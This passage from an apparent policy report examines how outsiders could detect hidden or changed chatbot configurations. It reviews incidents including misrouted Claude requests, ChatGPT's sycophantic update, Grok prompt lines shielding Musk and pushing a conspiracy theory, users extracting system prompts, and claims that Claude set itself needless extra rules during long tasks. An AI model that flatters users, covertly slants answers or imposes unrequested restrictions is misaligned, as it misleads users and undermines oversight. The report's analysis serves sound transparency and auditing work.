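The auditor would have to recruit many more people than the panel needs. About half of those who started the survey by Wang, Ho and Koyejo finished it, and 44% of the Instacart submissions were usable. At those rates, the auditor would need about 3,400 to 3,800 recruits to get 1,680 reliable volunteers. Replacing a quarter of the panel each month would take another 420 reliable volunteers a month. Paying each member $12 an hour, the rate in the 2025 study, to spend half an hour a week on the questions would cost about $520,000 a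 year.

The people within each group should also differ from one another. If all 84 volunteers on the free plan in Brazil were students from the same survey website, they would probably share many traits a chatbot infers, and the panel could miss an instruction aimed at parents or pensioners. The auditor should therefore recruit through several channels, such as survey websites, consumer groups and trade unions, and limit how many people come from each.

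## Incidents in which a changed configuration reached users

An auditor who finds nothing usually never learns whether they missed something. But when a company later discloses what it changed, when and for whom, outsiders can check who noticed the change and how long that took. Most of the known incidents were accidents that made answers worse, but they reached users through the same channels that a deployer-favoring instruction would, such as routing rules, edited prompts and updates first tested on a few people.

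### Anthropic's misrouted requests

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

The first bug began on August 5. Anthropic had set up servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could read a million tokens at once, and its software mistakenly sent some shorter requests to them. Those requests got worse answers. At first, the bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing (how a company spreads requests over its servers) made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

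The error affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A hypothetical example shows how errors in a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 messages, in ten conversations of ten messages, and 1% of all messages go to a faulty server.

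| The software picks a server anew for each | Users who meet the fault | Faulty answers per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| message | 63% | 1.6 |
| conversation | 9.6% | 10.5 |
| account | 1% | 100 |

If the software assigns the faulty configuration by message, most users get one or two bad answers and may dismiss them. Assigning it by account could instead give ten of 1,000 users only bad answers, while the other 990 don't see the problem. Anthropic's routing was between these two cases. It was sticky, meaning that follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server as the first, so some users fared much worse than average.

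An auditor who followed nine randomly chosen Claude Code users through the whole period would have had a 96% chance of including at least one who encountered the fault. Sending one Sonnet 4 question from each of nine accounts while the rate was 0.8% would have given the auditor a 7% chance of encountering it. A company's statement that a change affected "0.8%" is therefore hard to use unless it also specifies the period and whether the figure counts users or requests.

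The access route made an even bigger difference. On Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google's equivalent, Vertex AI, it stayed below 0.0004%, so an auditor there would have needed at least 750,000 separate requests for a 95% chance of encountering the fault.

The other two bugs began on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code. The other could make the model discard the most likely next word. Whether it appeared depended on unrelated details, such as whether engineers had debugging tools on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed this bug on one model, Claude Haiku 3.5. The company could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, even with full access to its own systems, but removed the faulty code there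 as a precaution.

Although complaints began in early August, Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. The first complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. The company's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Three bugs were also producing different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports contradicted one another. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them to that day's load balancing change. The company began deploying the routing fix on September 4 and finished on its own platform on September 16, six weeks after the error began.

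### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

A second wave of complaints, in March and April 2026, also had three causes, which Anthropic described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium because long waits were making the program look frozen. A notice in the program explained the change, and users could reverse it, but most kept the new default.

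On March 26, Anthropic made a change meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software delete it again at every later turn. Claude kept working, but increasingly without a memory of why it had made its earlier choices. The third change, on April 16, was the instruction to be less wordy, which limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool uses to 25 words.

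Each change affected a different group of users. A programmer who had manually set the reasoning to high and never took a long break would have avoided the first two, while a colleague who left sessions open over lunch would have encountered the second almost daily. None of the changes affected API users. Anthropic reversed the first change on April 7, fixed the second on April 10 and introduced the third on April 16. An auditor who tested on April 12 would therefore have found nothing wrong, even though that date fell in the middle of what InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes as six weeks of complaints.

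Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems in tests or in its staff's own use of the product. Many employees were using a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the deleted reasoning harder to reproduce. One concerned message queuing and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The overlap between experiments hid an effect in this case, whereas auditors usually worry about effects that appear only when experiments overlap. An outside auditor whose accounts had the new display would have had the same trouble.

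The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal tests. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests on each version. One of these tests showed that the length instruction reduced performance by 3% on both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew it at once. A drop of that size is hard to detect from outside. If a model solves 80% of tasks without the line and 77% with it, an auditor would need to run about 2,900 tasks under each prompt for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. An outside auditor would also lack the engineers' knowledge of which line to remove.

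One outsider, Stella Laurenzo, did produce systematic evidence by analyzing 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo reported that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to changing it straight away. InfoQ notes that the reported symptoms fit the causes Anthropic identified, although Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in the analysis. The analysis was possible because Claude Code users can keep detailed records of many similar tasks, which few people have for their shopping questions.

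Other points remain in dispute. According to InfoQ, a Reddit user found the instructions about length still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had withdrawn them. A commenter on the forum Hacker News suspected that Anthropic deleted old reasoning to save money and used shorter waits as an excuse. Outsiders can't settle either point by testing the chatbot's answers.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

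In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, much more sycophantic. The model told users what they wanted to hear, praising bad ideas and encouraging their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before the release. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use, and the results looked good.

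Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a fuller account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions on users. People preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day when using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to flatter and to keep the conversation going, but the company released it anyway.

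The A/B test was unlikely to catch the update's sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test partly measured something the model had learned to maximize. None of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy specifically.

OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on April 24, and it reached everyone on April 25. Some users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt to make ChatGPT less flattering. On Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

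People in the test arm had rated HH highly, but the general release drew an outcry within hours. Part of the explanation may be the number of users. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. If one user in 100,000 posts a public complaint, a full release produces 5,000 complaints, and the people posting them soon find one another. A test arm of 100,000 users produces only one, which looks like an ordinary complaint.

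A milder form of the same fault drew much less attention. The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. Users who enjoy a fault write to thank the company. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

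HH is a borderline case of a deployer-favoring configuration. It brought people back more often, which helps a company that sells subscriptions, and it gave them worse advice. But OpenAI did not set out to make it flattering, and said it launched HH because users who had tried it responded positively.

### Two changes to Grok's prompts

The closest public cases of instructions that served a company, or someone inside it, come from xAI. In February 2025, Grok 3's system prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Musk founded xAI and was then an ally of Trump, the US president.

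Users found the line without statistical analysis. According to eWeek, a user of X asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on the site and told it to print the instructions it was following. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits the screenshots to an account called Wyatt Walls, which posts about AI and law. Several other users pointed out the same line, which mattered because a language model may invent text when asked for its instructions.

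Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed it as soon as people pointed it out. When reporters for Futurism's *Get Grokked* asked Grok the same question and requested its instructions, the line was gone.

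The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) notes that the line was part of the instructions for web search. The line would therefore have affected only answers for which Grok looked up sources. xAI's explanation does not suggest that it limited the line to some accounts, but the company gave no figures. Grok 3 had come out the week before, so the line could have been in its prompt for about a week at most.

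If xAI had put the same line into the prompts of 1% of accounts, nearly everyone who tried to repeat the discovery would have found a prompt without it, and most people would probably have dismissed the screenshots.

The second change was much cruder. According to a company statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), someone altered the prompt of the Grok account that replies to people on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours, Grok answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. These questions included one about a picture of a dog and a baseball podcast's request for a player's statistics.

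This change was limited to a slice defined by access route, the public reply bot. Anyone could read the bot's replies and compare them, so the change was hard to hide. Aric Toler, a reporter at *The New York Times*, documented the pattern the same day, and two other news outlets confirmed it, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The company called the change unauthorized. It said that someone had bypassed its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), and it promised to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team and publish its prompts.

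It is less clear whose interests the May change served. Musk had repeatedly promoted claims about the killing of white farmers, but the episode embarrassed xAI. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* also points out that Grok has often contradicted Musk's views, for example on immigration. The February line fits the definition better because it shielded the company's founder from criticism and users were not told. However, xAI says it never approved the line.

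A possible third episode occurred between these two and remains unresolved. The Decoder reports that in tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt was unchanged. The outlet suspected that the company had retrained the model or otherwise adjusted it. That is plausible, but different search results or a routine update could also have softened the answers. Reading the prompt had exposed the February line but did not explain the change in April.

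### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic built a safeguard into Claude Fable 5 that weakened the model's help with developing frontier AI models. This is the closest confirmed case to a concealed configuration applied to a small share of traffic. According to the original description, reprinted in Willison (2026), when software detected a request about a topic such as the infrastructure for training large models, it could rewrite the prompt, alter the model's internal activity or apply a small modification to the model itself. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

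At that rate, an auditor sending random questions would need about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of triggering the safeguard at least once. An auditor who suspected the safeguard existed could trigger it far sooner by asking about training infrastructure, but would still have to recognize a deliberately weakened answer without seeing what Fable 5 would otherwise have written.

Anthropic had disclosed a safeguard that covertly limited Claude Fable 5's capabilities in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that describes its safety testing. The backlash began within hours of the model's release on June 9, and the company agreed the next day to make the limit visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

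Whether this counts as a deployer-favoring instruction depends on the motive. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives safety as the reason, because Claude might help other developers build dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. But a heading in the same document calls the original measure "competitive use safeguards", and Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models.

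In November 2026, after the safeguard had ended, some users claimed that Claude was still sabotaging long machine learning projects. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained it to do so, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). Arbus blamed overcaution, saying that during a long task Claude may set itself extra rules and keep following them when they no longer help. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) reports the same explanation. The explanation may well be right, since Anthropic had seen the problem in its own work too, but a user with a spoiled project can't tell overcaution from sabotage. Anthropic asked affected users to send their session identifiers so that it could look up what had happened.

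### How long detection took

The table compares the main incidents. Where the sources allow an estimate, it includes the delay before the company or the public recognized that something had changed.

| Incident | Who received it | Duration | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, misrouted requests (2025) | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | 6 weeks | users | about 3 weeks until an investigation |
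| Claude Code, less reasoning (2026) | users who kept the default | 34 days | users | complaints soon after; no exact date |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning (2026) | sessions resumed after an hour's break | 15 days | users, then staff | over a week to find the cause |
| Claude Code, length limit (2026) | users of three models | 4 days | staff, with a broader test | up to 4 days |
| ChatGPT, flattery (2025) | everyone using GPT-4o | 5 days | users | hours for users, 2 days for OpenAI |
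| Grok, sources on Musk and Trump (2025) | apparently all Grok 3 searches | about a week at most | users who printed the prompt | about a week at most |
| Grok, South Africa (2025) | the reply bot on X | several hours | users and a reporter | same day |
| Claude Fable 5, hidden limit (2026) | about 0.03% of traffic | up to 2 days | readers of the system card | hours |

People quickly noticed changes that were blatant and reached everyone, or that the company had disclosed in writing. The Fable 5 limit had by far the smallest reach, and people noticed it within hours only because Anthropic had described it. When outsiders could see only the answers and only some requests were affected, as with the misrouting, the fault took weeks to recognize, even though the company wanted to find it and could search its own records.

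Eight incidents are too few for firm conclusions, and they are not a random sample. A change that nobody noticed can't appear in the table, so the typical delay for all changes must be longer than it is for these eight.

### The absence of a confirmed case

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an instruction that favored the deployer, applied to only some users, and was kept secret. The February line in Grok's prompt protected the company's founder but apparently applied to all users. Anthropic's hidden limit applied to only some users, but the company had published it and cited safety as the reason. The faults in Claude Code and in request routing benefited no one.

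This is more reassuring the more likely such an instruction would be to become public. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that at least one exists. The lack of a public case should lower their estimate to 9% if such an instruction would have a 90% chance of becoming public, but only to 47% if it would have a 10% chance.

For a small slice, the lower figure seems closer to the truth. Users complained about Claude because it spoiled their work. The laptop instruction would give the student in Manchester a sensible list and no reason to complain. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only 15% of the people who used the secretive chatbot reported any bias.

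Confirmation is also an obstacle, because the decisive evidence in every row of the table came from the company. A company that has shipped a bug has good reason to explain it, because it wants its customers back. It would have much less reason to confirm that it had sold a place in its chatbot's recommendations. Without confirmation, the case would remain a rumor, like the claim that Claude Code's length limit was still in effect after its withdrawal.

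The best reason to expect a secret instruction to come out is that employees talk to reporters. Four of them told Hill and Valentino-DeVries how HH had performed in its A/B test. A commercial partnership involving salespeople, lawyers and engineers at two companies would be hard to keep secret for years. But adding an instruction can take far fewer people. According to xAI, one employee added the line about Musk and Trump without approval from anyone else at the company.

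## What companies publish and what the law makes them disclose

Auditors can also read the system prompts or policies on model behavior that some companies publish. European law now requires some companies to show regulators, auditors and researchers records that the public can't see.

### Published system prompts

Anthropic has the longest public record. Its published system prompts for Claude's website and apps go back to Claude 3 in July 2024, according to Willison, a software developer who tracks the prompts. Old versions stay online under their dates, so readers can compare them. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has entries for October 30 and November 9, 2026. The October entry lists extra safety measures for Fable 5.1 in biology, cybersecurity and "LLM R&D", the subject of the limit that caused the outcry in June. The November entry, which describes Fable 5.2, omits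 LLM R&D.

Comparisons like this are easy to automate. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes software that checks Anthropic's pages once a day and stores every change. An OpenAI model summarizes the changes, because Willison doesn't trust Claude to summarize its own instructions. The prompt for Fable 5.1 had a long new section against reproducing song lyrics, published within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. The rule probably protects the company, and it makes Claude less useful to people who want lyrics. But it isn't deployer-favoring in the sense used here, because anyone can read it.

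According to the summary, Anthropic had also dropped rules against thanking users for reaching out and inviting them to keep talking. Longer conversations may benefit the company, but the prompt gives no reason for the change. Willison also searched every earlier prompt for web addresses and found that Fable 5.1's was the first to include any outside Anthropic's own sites, for three sources of safety information about drugs. The same search would find an electronics chain's web address if Anthropic put it in a published prompt.

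Anthropic publishes only part of what Claude receives. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the pages for current models give one version of the core prompt, which the company uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that it doesn't publish. An earlier copy of the page didn't include this warning, so a reader could easily have assumed the published prompt was the only one.

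The omission matters for the laptop example because a buyer needs current prices. Web search will therefore often be on, and the published prompt will then be the wrong one to examine. The line directing Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump was also in its web search instructions.

The published prompt also omits text about tools and features. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that lets Claude end an abusive conversation. The model's answer included detailed rules for using the tool, though the published prompt no longer mentioned it. According to the answer, the rules came from blocks of text that follow the core prompt and depend on which features are on, such as memory, web search and file creation. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, but this account fits Anthropic's statement that other versions exist.

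The Opus 5 prompt also lists six reminders and warnings that Anthropic may send Claude during a conversation, when a classifier detects something or "another condition is met." It gives the purpose of one but not the wording of any. An auditor can't tell from the prompt what the other conditions are, or whether they depend on the user.

Anthropic publishes only one system prompt for each model and date, so any version written for a single country or experiment arm would go unpublished. The published prompts also exclude Claude Code's, so they would not have included the instruction that made Claude Code less wordy for four days in April 2026.

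xAI's record is better in one respect, because it separates access routes. In November 2025, xAI's public repository contained prompts for Grok's website, for the bot that replies to people on X and for a feature that explains posts, as well as text that xAI adds to API requests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). These differences can be substantial. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, points out that Grok 4's chat prompt told the model to take a nonpartisan view when a user demanded a partisan answer to a political question. The API prompt did not include that instruction.

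xAI's templates also show some of the conditions under which the text changes, but not which accounts meet them, and the published file may not match the one in use. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI's explanation blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct." Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that the line was not in the published history. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison urged the company to make each new prompt appear there automatically.

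The repository has since become outdated. A list of xAI's repositories from around September 2026 shows that the prompts were last updated on November 18, 2025, one day after the company announced Grok 4.1. Grok's prompts probably changed in the ten months after that. The outdated repository may be why Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publish its chatbot's prompts, although Chan had still counted xAI as publishing its prompts a month earlier.

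### Behavior policies and release notes

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not published their system prompts as of March 2026, according to Chan. Four months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had reported the same about both companies and about Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

OpenAI publishes a detailed policy, the *Model Spec* (2025), which outlines the intended behavior of the models behind all its products, including the API. Dated older versions remain online. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI calls it a public reference point that people can use to understand and criticize the company's approach. One of the three goals in the October 2025 version is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm.

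A behavior policy describes how a company wants its model to behave, which can differ from what users receive. OpenAI's Model Spec of April 11, 2025, already had a section on avoiding sycophancy, but two weeks later the company released the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Chan describes such a document as a baseline that helps a company recognize when its model has gone wrong. An outside auditor can also use it to decide which answers count as violations, but still has to find the accounts that receive those answers.

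Release notes also give the dates of changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records that the company began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, 2026, and updated the Model Spec on August 18. An auditor with a standing panel can compare answers from before and after such a date. But the auditor can't tell from the start date of a staged rollout whether a particular account had the new model a week later.

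The table compares the main documents of the three companies that publish something substantial.

| | Anthropic's prompt pages | xAI's repository | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | one version per model and date | several, last updated in November 2025 | none |
| Access routes | website and apps | website, X and API | one policy for all |
| Text for tools and features | mostly missing | some, such as Grok 3's search and memory passages | none |
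| Details about the user | only a placeholder for the date and time | conditions such as memory and type of device | none |
| Regional versions and experiment arms | none | none listed | none |
| Old versions | yes | yes, with at least one known gap | yes, of the policy |

An auditor could not learn from any of the three documents that a company had a separate version for one country or for 2% of users.

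### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet these duties. It must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, fundamental rights, minors and users' health.

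It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. Many ChatGPT conversations involve no search. The search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold, but not all of ChatGPT's users there use it.

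The Commission's designation of ChatGPT could be read as either excluding or including ordinary chats. When the Commission designated Snapchat, it included the social network but left out private messaging, which suggests that ordinary chats with ChatGPT may be excluded too. But its decision on ChatGPT does not appear to separate the service's functions. The law also requires a company to assess risks from systems related to its service, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as one. They expect the Commission to answer many of these questions through its supervision over the coming months.

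The dispute matters because users may not notice whether ChatGPT has searched the web. If only search is covered, a question about laptops might fall under the DSA when ChatGPT looks up prices but not when it answers without searching. OpenAI's software often determines whether ChatGPT searches, and the company could change the rule for this as part of an experiment.

Whether the law applies also depends on location. Neither of the two invented instructions would fall under the DSA, because the student in Manchester lives outside the EU and the tax on data centers is before an American state legislature. Suppose instead that the deployer gives the laptop instruction to 2% of adults on the free plan in Ireland.

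### Yearly audits and the advertising archive

Article 37 of the DSA requires OpenAI to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. Delegated Regulation 2024/436, which sets the detailed rules, also requires the company to explain the relevant algorithmic systems. Auditors may run their own tests, including experiments, on those systems.

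With these powers, an auditor could ask for every experiment that changed ChatGPT's search instructions in Ireland that year and examine the configurations directly, which would be far more informative than opening 300 accounts. However, the auditor's task is to check whether the company has met its duties under the law. An auditor could conclude that OpenAI had assessed its systemic risks properly without reading the prompt for each experiment arm. The company also chooses its auditor, although the DSA sets rules on independence. For example, the audit firm can't have sold the company certain other services in the previous year.

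The first companies the Commission designated had to comply from August 2023, and their audit reports came out around November 2024. On the same schedule, the first audit report on ChatGPT would come out in about April 2028, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the public version.

Article 39 requires a searchable public archive of advertisements. For each ad, the company must publish the content, the advertiser, who paid, the dates, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached in each EU country. Entries stay up for a year after the ad last runs. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that this duty will apply to ChatGPT just as OpenAI extends its advertising across Europe.

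The archive has the kind of detail an auditor would want about hidden instructions, including which groups were selected. If a shop paid for the laptop instruction, the recommendations might legally be advertisements, and leaving them out of the archive could be an offense. But the company compiles the archive itself, and would presumably leave them out if it were hiding the partnership. An instruction that served the deployer's own political interests would probably not count as an advertisement, because nobody would have paid for it.

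### Researchers' access to A/B tests

Article 40 of the DSA gives regulators and researchers separate rights to data. Its third paragraph lets a regulator require a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithmic systems. A university researcher must apply for access through a national regulator, and the project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or assess what the company does about them. A chatbot's favoritism toward one shop could count as such a risk, because the DSA lists harm to consumer protection among them.

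The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure and, in recital 13, gives examples of data that researchers can request. One example is data on "the testing of new features prior to their deployment", explicitly including the results of A/B tests. Others include data used to personalize recommendations and, for content moderation, logs of changes to the company's systems.

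This recital is probably the clearest support in European law for outside access to experiments, but a recital helps courts and regulators interpret a regulation and does not itself create a duty. The wording is also ambiguous for chatbots. A company could argue that an instruction it has given to 2% of users for a year is already deployed and so is no longer a test of a new feature. A researcher could reply that the recital only gives examples, and ask for the same information as a description of how the system works.

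The bigger obstacle is knowing what to request. Applicants must describe the data they want and the period it covers, and show that their request is necessary and proportionate to the research. "All experiments on ChatGPT since January" might be too broad. "Experiments that changed the ranking of electronics shops for adults on the free plan in Ireland in March" would be easier to justify, but only someone who already suspected the instruction would think to ask for it.

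Companies have to publish catalogs of available data to help applicants. The catalogs don't have to be exhaustive, and they focus on risks the company has identified in its own assessments, but researchers can also request data that a catalog omits. If OpenAI listed every A/B test with a short description, a researcher would have a starting point. A single entry reading "results of product experiments" would also help, because the researcher could then ask for an index before requesting any results. The regulation does not clearly require the full list or the single entry.

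The procedure is slow, as the table shows.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides whether to make a formal request to the company | 80 working days |
| Company asks the regulator to change the request | 15 days |
| Regulator answers | 15 days |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| The two sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | 40 working days |

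If the company contests the request at every stage, the process takes nearly eight months, or longer if the regulator explains why it needs more time for the first step. A 14-day experiment would have ended long before then, but the researcher could still study its records if they exist. A company can ask to change a request because it doesn't have the data, and the European Commission gives "the data does not exist" as an example of a valid explanation. A deployer that quickly deletes its experiment records might therefore have nothing to hand over.

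A company can also object that sharing the data would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. Commercial considerations alone don't automatically justify a refusal, but the regulator may impose stricter conditions, such as allowing researchers to analyze the data only on a secure system. The regulator also publishes a summary of each request, including the topic and the data involved, so a deployer still running the experiment would know that someone was looking for it.

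Researchers without this approval, including those at nonprofit organizations, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. This might cover millions of posts on a social network, but it covers much less on ChatGPT, where most conversations are private.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit research group, is already using the stronger form of access to study whether Google's AI summaries reduce visits to news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. Outsiders suspected that effect from the start. Researchers would have much less reason to apply for access to investigate a secret instruction that reaches only a small share of users, because they would be less likely to suspect it exists.

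### The AI Act and the system prompt

The EU's AI Act applies to the models behind chatbots, whether or not ChatGPT counts as a search engine. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among these powers.

A voluntary code, which companies can follow to show that they meet the law's requirements, sets out the details on system prompts. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits companies with the most capable models to sending a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The report must include "the system prompt", which the company may redact only where national security law requires.

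The code does not specify which prompt it means, although one model may run with many. Chan argues that companies must provide the prompts for all their own products that use the model, such as the website, the apps and the API. The AI Office needs the reports to judge whether a company has reduced the model's risks, and it can't do that from the API prompt alone if the website's prompt contains different rules. Chan does not think the code generally covers prompts written by other companies that build products on the model.

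The same reasoning could extend to experiment arms, since an arm may also remove or add a safety rule. But it would cover only differences that affect systemic risks, which under the code include loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. An instruction to slant answers about a law for millions of voters might count as manipulation, though one to list a particular shop's laptops first almost certainly would not.

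Even the prompts that the code covers may be out of date. Companies have to update a report when something seriously undermines their case that the model's risks are acceptable, and otherwise every six months for their most capable models. If each six-monthly report contained only the prompt in use that day, a 14-day experiment that began at a random time would have about an 8% chance of appearing in one.

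Chan suggests that the AI Office ask companies whether the prompts they submitted are current, compare those prompts with ones that outsiders have extracted, and request documents on how the company prevents unauthorized changes. These checks would be most useful for a product with one prompt. If a product has several experiment arms, an extracted prompt could differ from the submitted one because it was made up, outdated or taken from another arm.

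The AI Office can also request a detailed description of how a company builds the model into its products, which might cover routing and search tools. This description may be more useful than the prompt, which would not reveal a slanted search tool. API access to the model would help less, because the website can behave differently.

The public receives much less than the AI Office. Companies have to publish a summary only when it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it. A journalist therefore couldn't use the code to obtain the prompts a company had submitted.

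### American rules

The US government has addressed system prompts through its purchasing rules. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing the system prompt, but it may instead provide specifications, evaluations or other documents. The disclosure goes to the agency and concerns the product it is buying, so a vendor could fully satisfy the agency without revealing anything about what adults on the free plan receive.

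California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. The law focuses on catastrophic risks and does not list system prompts among the required contents. A system prompt that told a chatbot to favor a particular shop would be outside the law's purpose.

### The case for and against publishing prompts

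A common argument for withholding prompts is security. If a prompt describes which requests the model should refuse, an attacker can look for wording that it fails to cover. Anthropic weakens this argument by publishing prompts that include rules on weapons, malware and illegal drugs. Users also extract prompts from chatbots whose makers keep them secret, and Chan links to a public collection, though such copies can be unreliable. Some instructions carry little security risk, since attackers would gain very little from knowing that a chatbot prefers one electronics chain. If a passage is dangerous to reveal, a company can redact it and publish the rest.

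Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding experiments than for withholding established prompts. A competitor that could read every arm of every test would learn about products months before their release. But prompts that already reach everyone are hard to keep secret, and publishing them can help a company compete. When Anthropic began publishing its prompts in August 2024, experts thought this could give it an edge over rivals such as OpenAI, according to ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*. Companies could disclose the details of experiments to regulators or vetted researchers under confidentiality rules, as the DSA provides.

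Privacy is a strong reason not to publish the exact text each user's chatbot receives, since it may include facts from earlier chats, but publishing the template raises little privacy concern. Anthropic prints a placeholder where the date and time would go, and a company could do the same for a user's name, location or memories. An auditor would then know what kinds of information the prompt uses without seeing anyone's details.

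Anthropic said it published to help developers and the public understand how its models work. Igor Babuschkin, then at xAI, wrote that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do, a reason closer to an auditor's concerns.

Publication may constrain only honest companies. A deployer with a secret instruction could publish the ordinary prompt and omit the secret one, and the public might trust the chatbot more as a result. Grok's missing line from July 2025 shows that a published history can be incomplete even when a company presents itself as open.

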